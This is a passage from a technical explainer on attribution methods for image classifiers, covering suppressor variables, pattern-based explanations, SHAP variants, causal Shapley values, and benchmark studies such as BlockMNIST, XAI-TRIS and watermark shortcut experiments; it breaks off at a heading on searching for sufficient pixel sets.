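The sky helps because bright ground has two possible causes, sand and sunshine. If the ground is bright and the sky is dull, sunshine can't be the reason, so sand is more likely, and so is a camel. Statisticians call the ground reading a collider because it has two causes. Once its value is known, those causes become associated even if they were independent before.

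Suppressors and spurious features fail in different circumstances. A network that uses the sky to correct for daylight may misclassify a photo taken with a flash, which brightens the ground but not the sky.

Suppressors have been known in statistics since at least 1941, when Paul Horst and colleagues described them in a survey of methods for predicting success in jobs, school and marriage. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model still uses the patient's age to interpret the reading.

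### A worked example with two features

Stefan Haufe and others introduced the standard example in 2014. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model sees two numbers:

*x*<sub>1</sub> = *y* + *η*<sub>1</sub>

*x*<sub>2</sub> = *η*<sub>2</sub>

The noise terms *η*<sub>1</sub> and *η*<sub>2</sub> are normally distributed with mean 0, variances of 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8. So *x*<sub>1</sub> is the label plus noise, like the ground reading, and *x*<sub>2</sub> is only noise, like the sky reading.

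Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the classifier with the fewest errors. It answers +1 whenever *f*(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> is positive, with

*w*<sub>1</sub> = *α*, *w*<sub>2</sub> = −*α* · *c* · *s*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>2</sub>

Here *c* is the correlation, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the standard deviations of the noise, and *α* scales the weights to unit length. With the numbers above, *c* · *s*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>2</sub> is 1.01, and the weights are 0.70 and −0.71.

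The classifier therefore subtracts almost exactly *x*<sub>2</sub> from *x*<sub>1</sub>. This cancels much of the shared noise, reducing the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.8 · (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288. A classifier that uses only *x*<sub>1</sub> is wrong 13.2% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the one that uses both. A classifier that uses only *x*<sub>2</sub> can do no better than chance.

The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so it gives *x*<sub>2</sub> slightly more importance than *x*<sub>1</sub>. The exact ratio means little because it depends on the units. If *x*<sub>2</sub> were measured in units that made its variance 0.1, its weight would be 2.26 times that of *x*<sub>1</sub>, but every prediction would stay the same.

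For example, an input with label +1 and noise terms −1.2 and −1.0 has *x*<sub>1</sub> = −0.2 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = −1.0. The answer from *x*<sub>1</sub> alone would be −1. The full model scores 0.70 · (−0.2) − 0.71 · (−1.0) = 0.57 and correctly answers +1. The only positive term in that score comes from *x*<sub>2</sub>, which contains no information about the label.

### Patterns, PatternNet and PatternAttribution

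The weights are hard to interpret because they have two jobs, extracting the label and cancelling the noise. Suppose every input is a signal plus a distractor, *x* = *a* · *y* + *d* · *ε*, where the vectors *a* and *d* describe how the label *y* and the noise *ε* show up in the features. A linear model that recovers the label perfectly needs weights with

*w* · *a* = 1 and *w* · *d* = 0

The second condition makes the weights perpendicular to the distractor. If the distractor changes direction, the weights must change direction too, even though the label still appears in the same features. A "distractor" here is a component of the input and can be part of an informative feature, as *η*<sub>1</sub> is part of *x*<sub>1</sub>.

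Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues build on this analysis in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). They show that LRP, guided backpropagation and the older, related method DeConvNet don't give the theoretically correct explanation even for a linear model, and argue that a method for deep networks should at least work in this simplest case.

Their remedy extends an idea from Haufe's 2014 work, which replaces the weights with the covariance of each feature with the model's output. This is the pattern:

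*a*<sub>j</sub> = Cov(*x*<sub>j</sub>, *f*(*x*))

In the two-feature example, the pattern is 0.91 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and 0 for *x*<sub>2</sub>. The second value is zero because the best classifier removes from its output everything predictable from *x*<sub>2</sub>.

The pattern also splits a single input into signal and distractor. Dividing the pattern by the variance of the output, 0.64, gives 1.42 and 0. Multiplying these by the score of 0.57 gives an estimated signal of 0.81 in *x*<sub>1</sub> and none in *x*<sub>2</sub>. The estimated distractor is the rest of the input, −1.01 and −1.00. These estimates are fairly close to the true signal of 1 and the true noise of −1.2 and −1.0.

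For a deep network, Kindermans and colleagues estimate a pattern for each unit from the training images. PatternNet then runs the usual backward pass with these patterns in place of the weights. PatternAttribution instead uses the products of the weights and patterns, which shows how much each part of the signal contributes to the output. For the input above, it attributes all 0.57 to *x*<sub>1</sub>.

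In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested these methods on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images. The label affected the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a shared distractor affected the upper-left and upper-right corners. The upper-right pixels were therefore suppressors, useful only for removing the distractor from the upper-left pixels. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of these images and measured how often each method's map ranked a label-related pixel above an unrelated one. LIME levelled off at about 60%, compared with 50% for chance. PatternNet, PatternAttribution and the linear pattern came close to 100% when the signal was strong. Some other methods scored the upper-right corner above the lower-left one, which contained the label's signal without the distractor.

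The test favored the pattern methods because it counted a pixel as important if it was associated with the label, which is nearly what a pattern measures. More worryingly, the PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for single images closely matched each method's average map and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain. Such maps could be of little use for photographs, where an object can appear anywhere in the frame.

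Patterns can also misrepresent what a model uses. Suppose a cruder model ignores *x*<sub>2</sub> and outputs *x*<sub>1</sub>. The covariances are then 1.8 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and 0.51 for *x*<sub>2</sub>, so *x*<sub>2</sub> gets a substantial score even though the model ignores it. It got zero in the original example, where the model depends on it, because that model corrects for the noise optimally, which nobody can assume of a trained network.

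Later work tries to adapt the idea to single predictions of non-linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) starts with a local linear approximation, such as the one LIME fits, and converts its weights into a pattern. It reports fewer false positives on artificial images. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) studies another possible remedy, whitening, which transforms the inputs so that the features are uncorrelated. In the two-feature example, symmetric whitening reduces the ratio of the two weights from 1.01 to 0.39. The ratio doesn't reach zero, and the transformed *x*<sub>2</sub> contains some of *x*<sub>1</sub>, so it is a different feature.

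### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn the complaint about suppressors into a formal requirement. An attribution method has the statistical association property if it gives importance only to features that are associated with the label:

feature *j* is important ⇒ *X*<sub>j</sub> and *Y* are not independent

This property is necessary for a good explanation, but they don't claim it is sufficient. A method that assigned zero importance to every pixel would satisfy it. So would one that highlighted only sand, because the property doesn't separate spurious features from legitimate ones.

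Wilming and colleagues prove that several popular methods lack the property. The proofs are short because the model is linear:

- LIME fits a linear function near the input. The model is already linear, so with normally distributed samples the fit returns weights proportional to 0.70 and −0.71.
- Integrated Gradients averages a gradient that never changes, so the credit is *w*<sub>j</sub> · (*x*<sub>j</sub> − *x*′<sub>j</sub>), where *x*′ is the baseline. It is zero for *x*<sub>2</sub> only if the baseline happens to have the same *x*<sub>2</sub>. (The formula in the paper contains squares that don't belong there, but the conclusion holds.)
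- SHAP, when it fills in missing features with random draws from the data, gives *w*<sub>j</sub> times the feature's distance from its mean. The means are zero here, so the result is the same as for Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

SHAP still assigns importance to *x*<sub>2</sub> with conditional fillings, which respect the correlation between the features. If only *x*<sub>2</sub> is known, the expected output is zero, as it should be for a feature with no information about the label. But the Shapley value also averages in the case where *x*<sub>1</sub> is already known, and in that case *x*<sub>2</sub> changes the expected output.

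| Credits for the input (−0.2, −1.0), score 0.57 | *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients (zero baseline) and SHAP with random fillings | −0.14 | 0.71 |
| SHAP with conditional fillings | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.57 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and both kinds of SHAP give the larger credit to the feature that carries no information about the label.

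### Why removal tests reward credit for suppressors

Faithfulness tests cannot detect this, because removing a suppressor makes the model less accurate. Setting *x*<sub>2</sub> to zero raises the error rate from 3.1% to 13.2%. Shuffling its values between inputs raises the error rate to 19%, because the model then subtracts noise unrelated to the noise in *x*<sub>1</sub>. For the input in the table, removing *x*<sub>2</sub> lowers the score from 0.57 to −0.14 and changes the answer, while removing *x*<sub>1</sub> raises the score to 0.71. A deletion test would therefore favour a map that ranks *x*<sub>2</sub> first.

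Retraining after removal doesn't help either. A new model trained without *x*<sub>2</sub> still has an error rate of 13.2%, the lowest possible with *x*<sub>1</sub> alone. Haufe and colleagues include ROAR and ROAD among the tests with this limitation, and say that the attribution methods share it. On a narrower reading, the tests are correct, because they measure whether the model depends on a feature, and this model depends on *x*<sub>2</sub>.

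### A definition based on masks

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, offer a different definition of signal and distractor, as part of a method for adapting networks to erased distractors. They look for a mask *m* that divides each image into two parts. The definition has three conditions:

1. The part inside the mask gives the same label probabilities as the whole image: P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x* ⊙ *m*).
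2. The part outside carries no information about the label: P(*y* | *x* ⊙ (1 − *m*)) = P(*y*).
3. No smaller mask satisfies the first two conditions.

The part inside is the signal and the part outside is the distractor. Bhalla and colleagues point out that sand counts as signal if it correlates with the label.

Bhalla and colleagues motivate the definition by saying that a feature with no information about the label cannot help to predict it. The two-feature example contradicts this. A mask that keeps only *x*<sub>1</sub> satisfies the second condition but fails the first. For the input (−0.2, −1.0), the probability of the label +1 is 99.6% given both features and 38% given *x*<sub>1</sub> alone. The mask therefore has to include *x*<sub>2</sub>, so the definition counts the suppressor as signal. In their example of camel and cow pictures, Bhalla and colleagues expect the sky to be a distractor.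 By their definition, it would be signal in any collection of photographs where it helps to interpret the ground.

However, the mask definition handles another case better. Suppose two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Together the features determine the label, but neither is associated with it alone. A method with the statistical association property would therefore have to give both features zero importance, while the mask definition keeps both.

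This matters for photographs, where the class often depends on how pixels relate to each other. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that objects of different classes can occupy the same positions, so that each pixel takes much the same values in every class and only the combinations differ. It would make more sense to test whether whole objects or regions are associated with the label, but someone then has to define the regions.

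### Explaining the model or explaining the data

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues argue that explanations mislead users when they assign importance to features that have no association with the target. A doctor who sees age highlighted, and knows that age is unrelated to the disease, may reject a good model. Another doctor may start to treat age as a sign of the disease, and the map would reinforce this belief because the model uses age in the same way for every patient.

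Advice based on such explanations can also be wrong. The smallest change to the input (−0.2, −1.0) that makes the model undecided moves both features by about 0.4, but changing *x*<sub>2</sub> in the real world would not affect the label.

Clark and colleagues say that many developers and users believe LIME, LRP, Integrated Gradients and SHAP have the association property. They trace part of this belief to a well-known case in which an LRP map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. The researchers then checked the data and found that the watermark appeared in only one class. Only this check established that the watermark was a spurious feature, because the map would have highlighted a suppressor as well.

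Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In their second example, *x*<sub>1</sub> = *y* − *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the best model adds the two features and recovers the label exactly. Its output is statistically independent of *x*<sub>2</sub>. If something in the world changed *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub> would change with it and the output would stay the same. Similarly, when the sun comes out, the camel network's score stays the same because the ground and the sky brighten together, but editing only the sky in the image file changes the score. Whether the network uses the sky depends on which of these two changes one considers.

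Others reply that an explanation of a model should describe the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend this view for most, but not all, uses of explanations. They compared SHAP with random fillings, which never credits features the model doesn't use, to SHAP with conditional fillings, which can credit them.

In their first experiment, a model predicted who would default on a loan. For each applicant, they reset up to ten features to the average, in the order that each explanation ranked them. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking based on random fillings, because some features that the conditional version ranked highly had little effect on the model.

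In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to a drug as the sum of the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional fillings recovered more of the 40 genes, so they are more useful to a researcher who is looking for genes to test and doesn't care which ones a particular model picked.

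Chen and colleagues call the first approach true to the model and the second true to the data. These labels are useful but slightly oversimplified, because in the two-feature example the conditional version gives the suppressor 0.37 of the 0.57. The gene experiment probably didn't reveal this because the genes determined the label, so genes correlated with the 40 tended to be associated with the label too. In photographs the causal direction is usually reversed, since the animal determines the pixels, and Martin and Haufe note that suppressors arise most naturally in that situation. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) both describe the choice between the two kinds of SHAP as still contested.

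Suppressors are also worth reporting for a practical reason. If the correlation between *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> disappears after training, for example because a hospital replaces one of two measuring devices, the model's error rate rises from 3.1% to 19%. A model trained without *x*<sub>2</sub> would stay at 13.2%. An explanation that left out *x*<sub>2</sub> would not reveal this weakness to the people responsible for the model. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which features influence a model can help with debugging. They suggest combining the two views, for instance by reporting the features that both influence the model and are associated with the label.

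The case for keeping the two questions apart seems strong. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that however accurate a model is and however faithful its explanation, the two together don't justify a claim about how the world works. The two-feature example fits this argument, because the model is the best possible and its weights describe it completely, yet someone who took *x*<sub>2</sub> for a sign of the label would still be wrong. So Haufe and colleagues are right that people shouldn't read ordinary attributions as statements about the data, but it doesn't follow that a faithful account of the model should give *x*<sub>2</sub> an attribution of zero.

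The dispute also affects how to read benchmarks. A benchmark that marks an explanation wrong for crediting a suppressor measures association with the label, and it will penalise some explanations that describe the network accurately. The two sides disagree less about plain distractors, such as the meaningless block next to each digit in the artificial dataset BlockMNIST, provided the network ignores them.

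### Causal remedies

Statistics alone can't always separate a suppressor from a feature that helps to determine the label. In the product example, nature could pick both features at random and set the label to their product. It could also pick the label and the first feature at random and set the second feature to their product. The data would look exactly the same, but in the second case the first feature is a suppressor. (Martin and Haufe use a similar product to show that judging features one at a time is not enough, but with values of 0 and 1, for which each feature does carry some information alone.)

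*cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe's method, therefore requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. An ordinary Shapley value asks how much a feature changes the prediction once other features are known. cc-Shapley supposes instead that someone has set the other features by intervention, which cuts them off from their usual causes. The importance of feature *X*<sub>j</sub> next to a set *S* of other features is

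E[*Y* | *X*<sub>j</sub>, do(*S*)] − E[*Y* | do(*S*)]

where "do" marks the intervention. The method averages these differences over all sets *S* with the usual Shapley weights.

In the breakfast example, a patient's glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes. If the reading is 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% after a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate and 21% after one with 60 grams. A large breakfast has a negative Shapley value because it makes diabetes less likely for the same glucose reading.

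If someone set the glucose level artificially, it would no longer reveal anything about the disease, and neither would breakfast, so cc-Shapley gives breakfast zero credit. Information about breakfast counts towards the importance of glucose instead, because it helps to interpret the glucose level. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature with no open causal connection to the label gets zero credit, because intervening on other features can't create such a connection.

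Other causal versions of the Shapley value don't solve this problem. Martin and Haufe calculate that the method in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) still gives breakfast negative credit, because it explains the model's output instead of the label. Another version, do-Shapley, also intervenes on the feature being assessed. When the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, do-Shapley gives every feature zero credit because changing the features doesn't change the label.

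cc-Shapley is far from usable on photographs. It needs two newly fitted models for every feature and every set of other features, which is impossible even for 196 image patches. The graph is usually unknown, and a pixel has no fixed place in one, because the same pixel may show sand in one picture and sky in the next. Someone would first have to find variables such as "sand" and "daylight" in the images. Even then, the formula contains the label and not the output of any particular network, so its answer would concern camels and deserts. Sarpong and Commey warn against the reverse confusion, in which people read ordinary attributions as causal effects although the assumptions that would justify this rarely hold.

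## Experiments on images whose informative pixels are known

The correct heatmap for an ordinary photograph is unknown, so some researchers construct images in which the label depends on pixels they choose. They train a network on these images, check that it relies on the chosen pixels, and measure how much of each explanation falls on them. The same design can test trained explainers, for example on Hard MNIST (a harder version of the MNIST handwritten digits) and chest X-rays. It can also test simplified images, for example on composite pictures with injected distractors.

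Comparing an explanation with the known informative pixels is the weak step, because a network may use only some of those pixels. In one task from *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), every picture contains either a T-shaped figure near the top left or an L-shaped one near the bottom right. Both places count as informative, since the absence of a T identifies the class as well as the presence of an L does. But a network could classify the pictures using only the top left corner. A map highlighting that corner alone would describe this network accurately but lose points on any metric that requires both places to be highlighted.

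One way to forgive such omissions is to ask only what share of the highlighting lands on informative pixels:

importance mass accuracy = importance on informative pixels / importance on all pixels

The faithful map now gets a perfect score, but so does a map of the bottom right corner, which this network ignores. Wilming and colleagues took a similar precaution with their 8-by-8-pixel images. They set a threshold that at least 90% of the uninformative pixels fall below, and calculated what fraction of the pixels above it were informative. The methods ranked in much the same order as before, so LIME's poor result there probably wasn't a penalty for leaving out informative pixels.

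### BlockMNIST and the empty block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built each picture by stacking two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the label. The other, the null block, contained a square with two diagonals, regardless of the label. They trained a small ResNet and a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from all units in the layer below. Both kinds of network reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the null block left the prediction unchanged for almost every picture.

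The gradient maps of these networks highlighted both the digit and the null block. Shah and colleagues also used adversarial training, which slightly alters each training picture in the way that most increases the network's error. The resulting networks' gradient maps highlighted only the digit. Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also highlighted the null block for the ordinary networks but not for the adversarially trained ones.

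Shah and colleagues suspected that a map for one picture also highlights places where the digit appears in other pictures, and called this feature leakage. As a control, they made a version of the images with the digit always on top. The maps of ordinary networks then highlighted the digit but not the null block. The highlighting was probably not left over from the random starting weights, since the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times as large.

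### Why the gradient leaks

To prove that leakage can happen, Shah and colleagues simplified the pictures further. Each one is now a row of *d* blocks, and its label *y* is +1 or −1. A randomly chosen block *j* in the first half of the row contains the signal, and the other blocks contain only noise:

*x* = (*ηg*<sub>1</sub>, …, *yu* + *ηg*<sub>j</sub>, …, *ηg*<sub>d</sub>), with *j* between 1 and *d*/2

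Here *u* is a fixed pattern of length 1, the *g*'s are random vectors and *η* sets the strength of the noise. The theorem shows that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and noise below 1/(10*d*), some classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes has a gradient of equal size in every block of the first half and zero in the second half. The gradient therefore shows which blocks can contain a signal, but not which block contains it in a given image. According to earlier theory, training such a network leads to a largest-margin classifier if it converges. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds this particular one, but a real network with 10,000 hidden units behaved as predicted.

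The case with ten blocks of one number each and no noise is easy to follow by hand. Take the picture (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), whose label is +1. One rule that works is to add up the first five numbers. Its gradient is 1 in all five places, including the four that are empty. Another rule ignores every value between −½ and ½:

*f*(*x*) = 2 Σ<sub>i=1…5</sub> [max(*x*<sub>i</sub> − ½, 0) − max(−*x*<sub>i</sub> − ½, 0)]

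It gives the same answer for all ten possible pictures, but here its gradient is zero everywhere except in the third place.

Adversarial training favours the second rule. If an adversary can change every number by up to 0.35, the limit in the paper's experiment, the plain sum can fall from 1 to 1 − 5 · 0.35 = −0.75, which changes the answer. Under the second rule, the signal can fall to 0.65, which still gives a score of 0.3, and the changes elsewhere are too small to affect the score. In the experiment, the adversarially trained network highlighted only the place that held the signal.

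It is debatable whether leakage is an error. The plain sum is sensitive to the empty places, because a 1 in any of them would raise the score. Shah and colleagues accept that gradients reflect such hypothetical changes, but object that users will take a bright null block to mean that its present content mattered. That objection seems right for gradients, but the case against occlusion is weaker. Blacking out the null block didn't change the answers, but a confident network's score can change a lot without changing its answer, so part of the occlusion map may be correct.

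### DiffROAR on photographs

For photographs, Shah and colleagues adapted ROAR. They kept only the *k*% of pixel values with the largest gradients, set the rest to zero, and trained a new network on the results. They then did the same with the *k*% that had the smallest gradients, and took the difference:

DiffROAR(*k*) = accuracy with the top *k*% kept − accuracy with the bottom *k*% kept

A random ranking scores zero on average. Gradient rankings from ordinary ResNets scored below zero on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet when *k* was under about 40%, so the values ranked lowest were more useful to a new network than those ranked highest. For fully connected networks, however, the gradient ranking did better than a random one on pictures of house numbers and about as well on pictures of clothing.

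Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four collections. With 20% of the values kept, three other convolutional architectures scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

DiffROAR shares ROAR's weaknesses, since the retrained networks may learn different features and the shape of the removed regions can reveal the class. BlockMNIST therefore provides clearer evidence, although its images are much less realistic. Adversarial training also has drawbacks as a remedy, because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images and doesn't help explain an ordinary network already in use.

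### Hidden shapes and correlated backgrounds

BlockMNIST has no suppressors by design, but *XAI-TRIS* adds them to non-linear tasks. Each of its datasets has 40,000 greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, with T and L shapes on one of three backgrounds: independent noise at each pixel, smoothed noise, or an ImageNet photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring background pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape carries information about the noise under the shape, which makes that pixel a suppressor.

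| What determines the class | Accuracy of the fully connected network, smoothed noise | Accuracy of the convolutional network, smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|
| T or L in a fixed place, added to the background | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| T or L in a fixed place, multiplied with the background | 89.2% | 98.5% |
| T or L, moved and rotated at random | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Both shapes, with the same sign or opposite signs | 100.0% | 100.0% |

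The researchers compared sixteen explanation methods with simple image filters that don't use the network. With smoothed noise, an edge-detecting Laplace filter beat nearly all the methods on the moving shapes and on the task with two signs. Most methods also did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. No method was best overall. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best on the task with two signs, where both shapes have fixed positions, but they did worse when the shapes moved. This fits the earlier suspicion that their maps mostly reflect the average training picture.

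Two networks with nearly the same accuracy could also have very different maps. For the moving shapes, the convolutional network's maps were much better than the fully connected network's. The two networks may rely on different parts of a shape, which could explain some of this difference, but not why their maps also highlighted different background pixels.

The edge filter's success calls for some caution. To make the moving shapes learnable, the researchers had to give them a weight of 0.375 in the mix with smoothed noise, compared with 0.02 for the fixed shapes. The moving shapes therefore stand out, and the researchers warn that real objects are usually less conspicuous. Some of the maps that scored lower on smoothed noise may also have correctly shown a network using suppressors.

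The task with two signs presents the product example from the discussion of suppressors as an image, so no single pixel is associated with the label. The researchers describe their list of informative pixels as equivalent to one based on statistical association, but that list would be empty for this task. They count the pixels as informative because they used them to construct the label, which is more sensible. Gjølbye and colleagues ran their 2025 experiments on this benchmark and on brain scans with artificial lesions.

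### Watermarks and bright pixels

The edge filter's good showing raises the possibility that heatmaps mainly pick out whatever is visually conspicuous. Clark and colleagues tested this in 2026 with the watermarked cats and dogs. Besides the network trained on watermarks that went mostly with dogs, they trained one on pictures where half of each class had the watermark, and one on pictures without any. They then gave every network the same test pictures with and without the watermark, and calculated

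relative importance = average importance in the watermark's area / average importance in the whole picture

This number was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when the watermark was absent, for all three kinds of network. The table shows how much of the variation in this number each factor explains. Gradient SHAP averages gradients between the picture and randomly chosen baselines.

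| Share of variation explained by | DeConvNet | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP, ε-rule | LRP, αβ-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the test picture has the watermark | 45% | 64% | 63% | 67% | 54% |
| Whether the watermark went with the class in training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

For a Laplace filter, the first figure is 39%. Someone looking at one of these maps would see a bright watermark in either case and could hardly tell whether the network had learned it as a shortcut.

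Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright, and repeated the experiment. The pictures and the accuracy were essentially the same, but Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule now gave the watermark less importance than the same area in images without it. Integrated Gradients did so for two of the three kinds of network. This is roughly what one would expect from the common default baseline of zero, which favours bright pixels under the usual code and dark pixels under the reversed one. DeConvNet and the αβ-rule still gave the watermark more importance.

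A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. A network that had learned lightness as a shortcut scored an AUROC of 0.97 on similar pictures and 0.64 when lightness no longer correlated with the class. Its maps gave more importance to lightness in brighter pictures, but so did the maps of networks that could not have learned the shortcut, except when the maps were made with DeConvNet.

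Clark and colleagues conclude that these attributions depend largely on the picture and hardly on the model. Their data support the practical conclusion well: a bright watermark in such a map is very poor evidence of a shortcut. But the data don't establish that the attributions hardly depend on the model, because the study didn't measure how much the watermark changed each network's score. The watermark evidently had some effect even on the network trained without watermarks, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 when half the pictures had one, so highlighting it was partly correct. The study also ignored whether the credits were positive or negative.

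### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

The researchers in the watermark experiments knew where to look for the shortcut, but a developer often doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on a shortcut, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the class that went with the shortcut. They classed a network as relying on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

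They then compared each map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 when two maps are identical.

| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, network relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
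| Dogs, network relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they do so nearly as well when it doesn't. For the dog images, the plain gradient's similarity is even higher for the normal network than for the one that relies on the tag. The methods worked poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

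A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may have only untagged pictures to look at, so Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of shortcut networks and normal networks on untagged pictures. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps give no reliable warning. However, 0.2 to 0.4 is only weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps from those three methods did differ. We would need the similarity between two normal networks to tell whether the shortcut caused that difference.

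Their study with 200 participants is easier to interpret. The participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Only some of them knew that it might have learned a shortcut. Without explanations, the shortcut network got a median rating of 4, whether or not participants knew about possible shortcuts. With SmoothGrad maps, its median was 3 in both groups, while the normal network's was 4. The maps seem to have made people somewhat more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale. Participants rejected the shortcut network, with a median rating of 2, only when they knew about possible shortcuts and saw results from TCAV, a method that tests how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names in advance.

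Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain signs of a shortcut that people can't see. For each of three shortcuts (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 normal ones, then trained another classifier to distinguish the two groups using their Integrated Gradients maps. On maps from new networks, this classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time for simple flat shapes and 99 to 100% of the time for rendered 3D shapes. For the 3D shapes, it was at least 98% accurate even on pictures that didn't contain the shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class, where a person would see nothing suspicious.

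They also criticise the similarity scores, because maps of pure noise scored 0.965 or more in one of their tests. Adebayo and colleagues, however, measured a similarity below 0.001 between two random images. The two groups probably scaled the maps differently. If the values in both maps are tiny compared with the constant in the index, any two maps get a high similarity score.

Cardozo and colleagues show that the information is present, but their classifier learned from dozens of networks that had the shortcut it was supposed to detect. The shortcut was unknown only in that nobody pointed it out in the images. A developer who has a single network and does not suspect a shortcut has no such training set, so the more pessimistic result still holds in that case.

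### Whether the failures extend to vision transformers

BlockMNIST, XAI-TRIS, the watermark study and the tests by Adebayo and colleagues all used linear, fully connected or convolutional networks. The most recent, by Clark and colleagues, tested only one convolutional design and left other architectures to future work. These experiments therefore don't show whether the same failures occur in current vision transformers.

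Some of the causes have little to do with convolution. The leakage theorem concerns a fully connected network, and leakage can occur whenever the signal's position varies between images, as the position of objects in photographs does. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients should also favor bright pixels in networks without convolution. The relevance maps that Chefer and colleagues designed for transformers don't multiply by pixel values, so they may avoid that bias. But they use gradients with respect to the attention weights, so they could still leak.

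## Sufficiency and the smallest part of an image that keeps the decision

A set of pixels is sufficient if the network gives the same answer when those pixels keep their values and all the others are replaced with some filling. Some researchers require only that the predicted class still rank first, while others require its probability to stay above a threshold, such as 99%. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. It is a smallest set if no sufficient set in the image has fewer pixels.

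A set is necessary if replacing it, while keeping everything else, changes the answer. As an example, take a network that recognises a two-humped camel either from its head alone or from both humps together:

| Parts | Same answer from these parts alone? | Different answer without them? |
|---|---|---|
| Head | yes | no |
| Both humps | yes | no |
| One hump | no | no |
| Head and one hump | yes | yes |

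The head and the pair of humps are both minimal sufficient sets, but only the head is a smallest one. Neither is necessary, because the network can use the other instead. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines a "complete" set as one that is sufficient and necessary and contains no smaller such set. Here, the head together with either hump is a complete set.

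Sufficiency also depends on what fills the rest of the image. In the invented camel network, sand is sufficient when everything else is black. A stricter definition, from logic, requires the answer to stay the same whatever the other pixels contain. Sand alone fails this test because a bright enough sky would cancel it. Sand and sky together pass, since they contribute 6 points against the cow's 5 even if the animal contributes nothing. The stricter definition reveals the role of the sky, which the black filling hides. Nobody can test every filling of a photograph, but Kelly and Chockler also define a compromise in which the answer must stay the same for a chosen set of fillings.

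### Searching without trying every subset

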